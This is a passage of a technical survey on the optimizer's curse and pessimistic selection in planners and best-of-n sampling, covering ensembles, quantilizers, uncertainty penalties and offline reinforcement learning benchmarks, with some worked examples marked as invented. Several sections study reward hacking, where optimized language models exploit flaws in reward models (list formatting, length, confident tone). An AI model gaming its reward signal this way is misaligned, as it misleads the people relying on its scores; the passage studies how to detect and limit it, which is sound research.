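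$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\mu_i(g_i) + \mathbf{1}(A_i = g_i)\,\frac{Y_i - \mu_i(A_i)}{\pi_i}\right].$$

Here $g_i$ is the location the new policy recommends for person $i$, $A_i$ is the actual location, $\pi_i$ is the probability of that assignment, $Y_i$ is the outcome and $\mu_i$ is the model's prediction. The formula starts from the prediction and corrects it using the errors for people whose actual location matches the recommended one. An auditor can use it on a planner whose logs include some randomly chosen actions.

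After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the real records. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. About 34% of the refugees had found work under the actual assignments.

| Method | Original 2018 analysis | Updated data and models |
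|---|---|---|
| Fitted model alone | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Augmented version | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the 2018 results. They suggest that their models understated the differences between locations, which would offset the curse. When they pooled the smallest locations in the original analysis, both methods gave gains clearly above zero. The two papers are compatible, since Bastani and colleagues do not say that the real policies fail. But the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be half the predicted size, so the results do not rule out moderate inflation.

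### Performance curves and a baseline without search

The auditor should also plot true performance against the number of rollouts, the number of candidates $n$ and the search depth, changing one at a time. If the planner's score keeps rising while true performance falls, the search is exploiting errors. Each plot should include the policy without search, because a planner can improve with more search and still do worse than no search.

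Liu and colleagues included such a baseline, in which a network proposes one plan and the robot carries it out unchecked. The table compares the success rates of this baseline, the gradual search described above, and a method that uses the world model only to pick the best of many proposals.

| Task | One proposal, no search | Gradual search | Best of many proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a maze | 44.7% | 67.6% | 78.7% |
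| Pushing a block | 34.7% | 43.3% | 52.0% |
| Moving a cube | 100% | 49.3% | 100% |

Without the first column, the cube result would look like a triumph for choosing among proposals, when in fact the task needed no search.

Such curves are noisy. Three runs of the gradual search with the same model on the same 50 maze tasks solved 68%, 80% and 68% of them, and nearly half of the tasks changed outcome between runs. In a test that adjusted the proposals before choosing one, success rose from 84.0% with no adjustment to 94.7% with two adjustment steps, then fell to 90.7% with 20. Each success rate in this test comes from 150 attempts, so the rise is clear but the fall could be due to chance.

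### The selected answer and the best one available

For sampled answers, the auditor can score every candidate with a trusted measure and compare the selected answer with the best one. In the reasoning experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, the gap between the two was about 7 percentage points with eight answers. A large gap means the scorer ranks worse answers above good ones. If the gap is small but the results are still poor, few of the sampled answers were good.

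Liu and colleagues measured both problems by running eight plans from each of three sources at 300 saved states. Picking at random from a source's eight plans would find the best one 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Model picks the best | Real error of the pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual search | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded movements | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

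The same model ranks recorded movements fairly well but ranks the results of its own search no better than chance. An audit that used only recorded data would miss this failure. Recorded movements also gave the worst picks, because few of them led towards the goal.

The "best available" answer is the one with the highest of many noisy scores, so the gap between it and the chosen answer tends to look too large. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, the gap between the best test score and the test score of the model chosen on validation data grew from 0.11 percentage points with two candidates to 0.27 with 80. Part of that growth comes from the optimizer's curse in the test scores. Splitting the test data, as the double estimator does, removes that part.

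### One planner through the tests

Suppose a delivery company's planner chooses among 20 routes with a learned traffic model and scores each route by its average minutes to spare. All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor runs 2,000 deliveries at each setting, which gives each real average a standard error of about 0.45 minutes.

| Rollouts per route | Winning score $X$ | Fresh rollouts $F$ | Second model $G$ | Real result $R$ |
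|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route, no search | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 128 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

On the usual route, both models are nearly right. With eight rollouts, the winning score is 10 minutes too high. Sampling noise adds 5 of those minutes, errors found only in the planner's own model add 2.5, and errors shared by the second model add 2.5. The figure for noise is plausible because, if single rollouts have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the curse would add 6.6 minutes for 20 equally good routes, and less if some routes are better than others.

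With 128 rollouts, the noise is almost gone, so an auditor who stopped after the fresh rollouts would pass the planner. But the total gap is still 9.5 minutes, and the deliveries now do worse than on the usual route. The planner has become better at finding routes that its model overrates. Testing with the second model shows 5 minutes of this error, and the other 4 show up only in real deliveries.

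Even tests on real deliveries can miss rare disasters. If none of 2,000 deliveries ends in a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. If each breakdown delays a delivery by a full day (1,440 minutes), that rate would worsen the average by about 2 minutes, which is more than the planner at its best setting gains over the usual route.

Repeated testing also weakens the tests. A builder who adjusts the planner until it passes has selected on noise in the audit. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes the same bias in choosing models by their validation scores. The final version therefore needs to be tested on deliveries that weren't used in the adjustments.

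## Making the scores more pessimistic

The right correction depends on which error an audit has found. More rollouts or shrinkage will reduce sampling noise, but model error needs a separate correction. Even with perfectly accurate scores, a planner may need to avoid actions with rare bad outcomes that its owner cannot tolerate. Correcting one of these problems may not help with the others, and can make them worse.

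Suppose a delivery planner chooses among three routes and scores them by minutes to spare. (The numbers are invented.)

- The town road leaves 4 or 6 minutes with even odds, an average of 5.
- The bridge leaves 10 minutes on 95% of days. On the other 5% it closes and the delivery is 30 minutes late. The average is 8.
- The bypass is new, and the traffic model has seen almost no journeys on it. The model predicts 12 minutes to spare in every rollout, but the true average is 2.

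A company that cares only about the average should take the bridge.

### Rules for real chance

Let $R$ be an action's return under the model, and let $R_u$ be its quantile at level $u$. A planner that wants protection from bad luck at level $\tau$ can score the action by the quantile $R_\tau$, by the worst case $\min R$, or by the conditional value at risk,

$$\text{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau R_u\,du,$$

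which is the mean of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. *Quantile Maximization* treats the worst case and the best case as the two ends of one family of quantile rules.

With $\tau = 10\%$, the bridge's quantile is 10, because closures make up only the worst 5% of days. Its conditional value at risk is $\frac{1}{2}(-30) + \frac{1}{2}(10) = -10$, because half of the worst tenth of days are closures and half are normal days. Its worst case is −30.

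The planner estimates conditional value at risk from $k$ rollouts by averaging the lowest $\tau k$ results. This estimate is noisy because it uses little of the data. With 100 rollouts of the bridge, its standard error is about 9 minutes, ten times that of the plain mean. The worst case has the opposite problem to the maximum, because it can only fall as rollouts are added. The chance of sampling a closure is 40% with ten rollouts and almost 100% with a hundred, so the bridge's score depends on the computing budget.

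None of these rules corrects model error, so all three leave the bypass at 12.

### Penalties for model error

To correct the bypass, the planner needs information from outside its own rollouts. One source is an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. If model $i$ gives action $a$ an average return of $\mu_i(a)$, the planner can use

$$\bar\mu(a) - \lambda\, s(a) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_i \mu_i(a),$$

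where $\bar\mu(a)$ is the mean of the models' estimates, $s(a)$ is their standard deviation and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum of ten value functions in robot control is an example of the second rule. Another source is a measure $u(a)$ of how unlike the training data an action's inputs are, which gives the score $\mu(a) - \lambda\,u(a)$ and needs only one model of the world.

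*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) describes two systems that use this approach to learn robot control from recorded data. MOPO subtracts an ensemble's uncertainty from the predicted reward at each step, and MOReL uses disagreement between pairs of models to detect unknown states. The lower confidence bound that Go programs use to pick a move has a similar form, but its penalty measures sampling noise and shrinks to zero as visits accumulate.

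Every such penalty needs an uncertainty estimate that is high where the model is wrong. If the estimate is low there, the planner still picks the overrated action. An estimate that is high where the model is right makes the planner reject good actions.

The spread of all the predictions together is a poor estimate because it mixes two things. Across an ensemble,

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each model} + \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

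The first term is real chance as the models see it, and the second is their disagreement. Oren, Spaan and Böhmer (2022), in *E-MCTS*, make a similar separation in tree search. Averaging over nodes deals with chance, they point out, but not with the errors that a learned function makes in states it has never seen. They also describe how to carry that second kind of uncertainty up the tree. In a simple version, the variance of a path's return is

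$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2k}\sigma_k^2 + \gamma^{2T}\sigma_V^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the uncertainty at step $k$ and $\sigma_V$ is the uncertainty of the value at the end. Three steps with an uncertainty of 1 each and a final value with an uncertainty of 4 give $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ without discounting. If the errors all had the same cause, they would add up to 7 instead. Oren and colleagues add this uncertainty to the score, so that an agent in training explores what it doesn't know. A pessimistic planner would subtract it.

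The same confusion can arise with reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, lists some that train a reward model to predict a variance along with each score. That variance reflects noise in the ratings, which can be low even when the model badly misjudges an answer.

### Quantilizers

A builder can limit how strongly the planner selects on the scores instead of correcting them. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. The trusted distribution might be the actions experienced people take. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

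If the trusted distribution picks action $a$ with probability $p_0(a)$, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most $p_0(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the score leaves out, the expected cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_a \frac{p_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[c].$$

Picking from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm on average as following the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. Suppose people choose some disastrous action once in a million decisions. A planner that maximizes a faulty score might choose it every time, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ chooses it at most once in 100,000.

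The builder doesn't need to know what the cost is or where the scores are wrong. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher. The guarantee limits each action's probability to $p_0(a)/q$, so the best strategy gives the top-scoring actions exactly that probability. Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-$n$, which picks at random from the top $1/k$ of sampled answers, is a quantilizer with the language model as its trusted distribution.

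The guarantee depends on harmful actions being rare in that distribution. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this: people may forget to mention a mistake when they write down a goal, but they are unlikely to keep making it themselves. The guarantee is weak if ordinary actions already do a lot of harm, because it allows up to ten times as much. It also weakens when the planner makes many decisions. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that acts six times in a row can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Ranking whole plans and picking from the top 10% keeps the factor at ten, but this requires a trusted distribution over plans.

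According to *When to use quantilization*, the method works best when some fairly common actions are much better than the typical one. Otherwise, imitating the trusted distribution is better.

### Three routes under ten rules

The table shows the three routes' scores under each rule. Five traffic models estimate the average time at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 minutes for the town road, 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0 for the bridge, and 3, 8, 12, 16 and 21 for the bypass. The planner's own model gives the middle estimate for each route. The unfamiliarity measure is 0 for the town road, 1 for the bridge and 8 for the bypass, and $\lambda$ is 1 throughout. The trusted distribution comes from the company's drivers, who take the town road on 60% of trips, the bridge on 38% and the bypass on 2%.

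| Rule | Town road | Bridge | Bypass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 5 | 8 | 2 | bridge |
| Mean of the rollouts | 5 | 8 | 12 | bypass |
| 10% quantile | 4 | 10 | 12 | bypass |
| Conditional value at risk, 10% | 4 | −10 | 12 | bypass |
| Worst case | 4 | −30 | 12 | bypass |
| Mean minus total spread | 4.0 | −0.7 | 5.8 | bypass |
| Mean minus disagreement | 4.9 | 7.3 | 5.8 | bridge |
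| Minimum of the five models | 4.8 | 7.0 | 3.0 | bridge |
| Mean minus unfamiliarity | 5 | 7 | 4 | bridge |
| Quantilizer, top 20% (chance of choosing) | 0% | 90% | 10% | usually the bridge |

The rules for real chance all choose the bypass, which is the worst route. The minimum of the five models' scores is the closest to the bypass's true score, but it is still a minute too high because all five models overrate that route.

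Penalising total spread does harm even without the bypass. Of the two older routes, the town road scores 4.0 and the bridge −0.7, so the search picks the town road and loses 3 minutes per trip on average. Nearly all of the bridge's penalty comes from closures, whose frequency the models estimate well. A company that makes thousands of deliveries and cares only about the average should accept the risk of closures.

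A company that must avoid late deliveries needs both kinds of correction. For each route, it can compute the conditional value at risk under each of the five models and use the lowest as the route's score. If each model predicts the same spread around its own average, the scores are 3.8 for the town road, −11 for the bridge and 3 for the bypass, so the planner chooses the town road.

### Ensembles of reward models

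*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in best-of-$n$. The setup was similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of the true reward. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. The paper compared the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

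The mean can still favor a bad answer that one member overrates. If four members correctly score a bad answer at 0 and the fifth scores it at 10, its mean is 2, higher than the mean of a good answer that all five score at 1. The minimum correctly ranks the good answer above the bad one, with scores of 1 and 0.

With ensemble members of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, all three rules improved the true reward by about 30% over the average single model. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. With these noisy labels, the true reward eventually declined under the mean as $n$ grew, but showed no decline under the minimum or the variance penalty. When they trained a language model against the ensemble instead of just selecting answers, neither the minimum nor the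 variance penalty was enough by itself, and they also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and made five reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. For best-of-$n$ on a summarization task, they used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected summary beat one from the base model.

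| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, shared pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Five members, separate pretraining, mean score | 90.0% |

The choice of aggregation rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others, although it did slightly better than the mean with smaller reward models on this task.

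Taking the minimum can also fail for a technical reason. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so each member can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. The lowest score may then come from the member with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each member to keep its scores near zero.

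Even pretraining the ensemble members separately did not remove some errors. About half the answers from an assistant trained against an ensemble were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Combining the members' scores did not remove these habits because nearly every member rewarded them.

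The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, ensembles helped, and the worst remaining failures occurred when a language model was trained against the scores. Such training can move the model further from familiar answers than best-of-$n$ does. The real preferences may also have contained biases, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, that every ensemble member could learn and exaggerate.

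### Why similar members share errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors limit an ensemble. Let each of $J$ members have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The mean score then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55%. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, five members reduce it by only 23%, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 29%. If the errors are normal, the optimizer's curse shrinks by the same percentages. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

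The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their mean, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Disagreement among the ensemble's members falls as their errors become more alike, so a penalty based on disagreement is smallest when the ensemble's mean is least reliable. No analysis of the scores alone can fix this. Suppose every member gives an answer an extra 3 points for its confident tone. The scores would be the same if the answer really were 3 points better. To tell these cases apart, the builder needs an outside check, such as exact answers or people's judgements.

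Afrin and Shihab also tried several rules with five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, choosing from 32 answers to each problem. The mean picked a right answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked one for 13. The best single model, selected using other problems, picked one for 9. The model that generated the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so this test could not have detected a modest difference between rules.

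Ensembles that use fewer computing resources tend to have members that are more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some whose members share one network except for their final layers, and others that add small trainable adapters to a common model. One comparison found the adapters more effective against reward hacking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) fits ten scoring heads onto one frozen model with 2 billion parameters. This ensemble takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of 90, but only 20,480 parameters differ between members. If the frozen model represents a wrong proof and a right one in the same way, each head will give both proofs the same score.

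Singh measured how sharing parameters affects the penalty in a learned model of a four-legged robot, an ensemble whose five members share 89% of their parameters. The members' disagreement was strongly correlated with the model's errors (rank correlation 0.90 over 100 simulated steps), but it was far too small as an estimate of their size. If it were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of errors would fall within it, but only 16% did after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

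The shortfall grew with the horizon, whereas a larger $\lambda$ could only make up for a constant one. The disagreement needed multiplying by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over 100 steps, so a penalty tuned on single steps would be nearly five times too small over the longer horizon. One reason is that the released code averages the members' predictions after every step and feeds the average back to all of them. When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. In a smaller comparison, members trained separately from the start also gave more realistic estimates. Singh did not train a robot controller, so the effect of these errors on behaviour is unknown.

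### The caution method

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid the expense of an ensemble by using one reward model and one small extra network. They reverse a technique called curiosity, in which an agent in training earns a bonus for reaching states that a predictor network gets wrong, since a large error suggests that the state is new. In best-of-$n$, caution turns that bonus into a penalty:

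1. Freeze the reward model. For each prompt $x$ and answer $y$, take the list of numbers $T(x,y)$ that its tenth layer computes.
2. Sample ordinary answers from the language model and train a predictor network $P$ to reproduce $T(x,y)$ for them. The answers need no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the prediction error $u(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$. It should be small for answers like those in training and large for unusual ones.
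4. Put the rewards $r$ and the errors $u$ on a common scale, and return the candidate with the highest $r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y)$.

Scoring a candidate this way takes about as much extra computation as running the reward model again. InferenceTimePessimism, by contrast, limits how likely any answer can become, whether or not the answer looks unusual.

The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.2 3B generated up to 512 answers per problem. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512.

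| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model's curve rises and then drops by nearly 8 points, while the curve with the penalty stays almost flat after its peak. With 512 samples, the penalty adds 9.6 points. The paper describes the improvement with $n$ as monotonic, but its table shows a decline of 1.5 points from the peak.

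On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, using both still lost 7.5 points from the peak, so the penalty slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is misleading on problems this far from its training, and that picking the most ordinary answer is safer.

Part of the gain may come from penalizing badly formatted answers. The prompt asks for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the marker, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The researchers note that on easy problems, the penalty alone at least filters out answers in the wrong format. A simple format check would do that too, but they report no comparison with one.

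They also varied the design on GSM8K, with weights from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). With 512 samples, accuracy rose from 71.2% at a weight of 0 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. (The appendix gives the weight in the main experiments as both 0.2 and 0.8, and only 0.8 fits the results.) Replacing the reward model's internal numbers with those of a random network, as curiosity methods often do, gave at most 74.9%. A predictor with a simpler design than the reward model reproduced the reward model's internal numbers less accurately but selected better answers (82.2% correct, compared with 80.2% for the more accurate predictor). The more accurate predictor probably reproduced the numbers for strange answers too, so those answers avoided the penalty.

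### What the theory of caution assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-$n$ in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of normally distributed features. The true reward is a weighted sum of a few relevant features. The reward model weights those correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the true reward has standard deviation $a$ and the reward model's error has standard deviation $b$, this is the earlier case of quality plus independent normal error. Compared with the best available answer, best-of-$n$ loses a fixed share of the true reward,

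$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2/a^2}},$$

which is 29% if $a = b$.

Suppose the penalty is roughly proportional to the size of an answer's irrelevant features, and $\lambda$ is large enough to cancel any reward those features could add. The loss then provably stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $n$. Since the best available reward keeps growing with $n$, the share of it that is lost shrinks towards zero, and the lead over best-of-$n$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$.

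With a single irrelevant feature, $a = b = 1$ and an exact penalty, the penalty cancels the error of every overrated answer and lowers the scores of underrated answers further. About half of the candidates are therefore ranked by their true quality. With 1,000 samples, the winner's true reward averages at least 3.0, compared with 2.3 for best-of-$n$ and 3.2 for the best answer available.

The main assumption is that the predictor's error measures the irrelevant features. This holds in the proof because the predictor is trained only on answers in which those features are exactly zero, while the candidates have them in full. In the experiments, the training answers and the candidates came from the same language model. In the theory's linear version, a predictor trained that way would learn the irrelevant features too, and the penalty would vanish.

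The proof also uses a random target network, which did poorly in the experiments, and assumes that the relevant and irrelevant features are uncorrelated. In this setting the true reward of best-of-$n$ always rises with $n$, so the theory does not reproduce the decline on GSM8K that caution reduced.

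## What pessimism costs

A delivery company that penalises unfamiliar routes avoids the bypass, which its model overrates, but it may also avoid a new route that really is faster. The cost of a pessimistic rule is the true reward it gives up compared with the best rule for the same model and computing budget. If $J(r)$ is the average true reward under rule $r$, a rule $p$ costs

$$\max_r J(r) - J(p).$$

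Extra computation, such as MRS.Q's longer training, is a separate drawback. MRS.Q's slightly lower score on DeepMind Control is not evidence that pessimism hurts performance either, because the score fell further when the search averaged the value functions instead of taking their minimum.

### How large a penalty is too large

Suppose the planner scores each action by $m - \lambda u$, where $m$ is the model's estimate, $u$ its uncertainty and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. An unfamiliar action has the higher estimate, $m_U > m_F$, and the higher uncertainty, $u_U > u_F$. It loses to the familiar one when

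$$\lambda > \frac{m_U - m_F}{u_U - u_F}.$$

Suppose the company has a tunnel as a fourth route. The tunnel has an unfamiliarity of 4, and the model correctly predicts that it leaves 11 minutes to spare. As before, the model predicts 5 minutes for the town road, 8 for the bridge and 12 for the bypass, which actually leaves 2. Their unfamiliarities are still 0, 1 and 8.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Route chosen | True average | Cost |
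|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | bypass | 2 | 9 |
| 0.25 to 1 | tunnel | 11 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | bridge | 8 | 3 |
| above 3 | town road | 5 | 6 |

If the uncertainty measure had rated the tunnel at 8 and the bypass at 4, the bypass would have scored better than the tunnel at every weight $\lambda$, so the best option the company could have chosen was the bridge.

The best weight therefore depends on how uncertainty relates to error. Suppose the model overrates actions by $cu$ on average, regardless of their estimates. The expected true value of an action is then $m - cu$, so $\lambda = c$ gives the highest expected reward. If the uncertainty estimates are ten times too small, $\lambda$ has to be ten times larger. If familiar and unfamiliar actions are overrated equally, the best weight is zero and a penalty can only reduce reward. *MOPO* (2020), which introduced the penalty method of that name,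 likewise recommends raising the weight if the uncertainty measure understates the error and lowering it if the measure overstates the error.

A builder who wants a guarantee has to pay more. Suppose $\lambda$ is large enough that $|m - \mu| \le \lambda u$ for every action, where $\mu$ is the true value. If the planner chooses action $c$ and the best action is $b$, then

$$\mu_c \;\ge\; m_c - \lambda u_c \;\ge\; m_b - \lambda u_b \;\ge\; \mu_b - 2\lambda u_b.$$

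The loss is at most twice the best action's penalty. For the four routes, this guarantee requires $\lambda \ge 1.25$, because the model overrates the bypass by 10 minutes and its unfamiliarity is 8. At that weight the planner takes the bridge and loses 3 minutes, although it would have taken the tunnel at a weight of 0.5.

*MOPO* proves the same bound for whole policies, with $u_b$ replaced by the uncertainty along the policy's simulated path. The guarantee is most useful when the data are patchy. The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly.

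A large penalty is harmless if it is the same for the options being compared, since only the difference $u_U - u_F$ matters. Similarly, *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that arbitrarily strong pessimism can still generalise optimally in tasks with symmetries, such as a maze and its mirror image, if the pessimism respects the symmetry. If the data make the penalty differ between mirrored situations, the learner may need extra training examples, such as mirrored copies of the data.

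### How well uncertainty tracks error

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out until training is over. For *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles on recordings of two simulated robots, then computed the rank correlation between each uncertainty measure and the real error in the predicted next state. They computed it for recordings of other agents and for plans from agents that had learned to exploit the model.

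| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah: other recordings | HalfCheetah: exploiting plans | Hopper: other recordings | Hopper: exploiting plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise any model predicts (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
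| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

For HalfCheetah, every uncertainty measure did worse on plans that exploit the model's errors, where accuracy matters most for planning. The best measure combines disagreement between models with the noise each model predicts, so it would also penalise real randomness, such as that of dice or traffic. The test could not reveal this problem because the simulators are deterministic. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model overrates uncertain actions, because the error in a predicted state doesn't indicate whether the model overestimated or underestimated an action's value.

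The measures detected large errors better than they detected unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble's standard deviation ranked a case from the worst 10% of errors above an ordinary case 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a case from the 10% furthest from the training data. This limits the penalty's harm to planning, because a planner can still use unfamiliar actions that the model predicts well.

### Scores at different penalty strengths

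The usual test for these methods is D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. *MOPO* compares its penalised method with MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of 12 datasets, in one case from 9.7 to 63.3.

The exception was a mixture of medium and expert recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the score fell from 56.0 to 23.7. Too much pessimism probably didn't cause the drop, because Lu and colleagues later reached 105.8 on that dataset with the same uncertainty measure and a weight of 39, while MOPO had tried only 1 and 5. They also used more models and much longer simulations, so the higher weight may not explain all of the improvement.

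Across the 12 datasets, tuning the weight, the measure, the number of models and the length of the simulations raised the average from 34.2 to 65.2. With the same measure, the best weight still ranged from about 1 to 37. One automatic setting for all the datasets averaged 49.0, so a builder who cannot tune for each task may score much lower. Sensitivity to the weight also varies between measures. For *SUMO* (2024), which estimates uncertainty by searching for similar recorded data, weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave similar results on the one dataset tested.

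Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, compared weights on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and found that a weight of 1 worked best. With weights of 0.5 or less, the controller earned high rewards in the learned model but collided with things or failed to walk under the real dynamics. With weights of 2 or more, it became too conservative, keeping to movements the model had learned well.

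In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent needs the penalty at all. Their example has two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the recordings contain no plays of the second. An ensemble's predictions disagree about ten times as much on the second machine, so a large enough penalty keeps the agent on the first for all 100 rounds.

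Suppose instead that an agent tries the second machine ten times and then always knows which machine is better. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the agent collects 90 on average, while the penalised agent collects 50. If the second machine pays 10% of the time, the agent collects 46 on average, 4 less than the penalised agent.

NEUBAY trains an agent with memory to do well on average across 100 learned models, so that it can adapt once it starts acting. The table shows the effect of adding a penalty.

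| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant robot in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Small penalties barely changed average results on the D4RL walking and running tasks, and large ones clearly worsened them. Large penalties made results significantly worse on six of eight datasets of poor behaviour, where the agent has most to gain from departing from what was recorded. They hardly affected results on datasets that mix medium and expert behaviour. The comparison favours the unpenalised agent, because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for it and kept those settings when they added penalties.

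The averages also obscure some large gains from pessimism. On medium-quality Hopper recordings, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and fell much further behind in the mazes.

NEUBAY also has a safeguard that ends a simulation when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recordings. Lowering that limit to the 90th percentile, a seemingly more cautious setting, cut the D4RL score from 80.1 to 22.5. When simulations are shorter, more of each simulation's score comes from the value function, which overrated the states where they ended.

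Caution at one stage of training may even make a later stage worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on recorded preferences at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training held it to familiar behaviour. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and measured each version's true accuracy on GSM8K. The more conservative the first stage, the more damage reward hacking did in the second, though three versions would fall into that order by chance one time in six.

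### The robot that stops

Pessimism can also leave a planner with no acceptable action. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. A path usually exists, since people regularly walk through such crowds.

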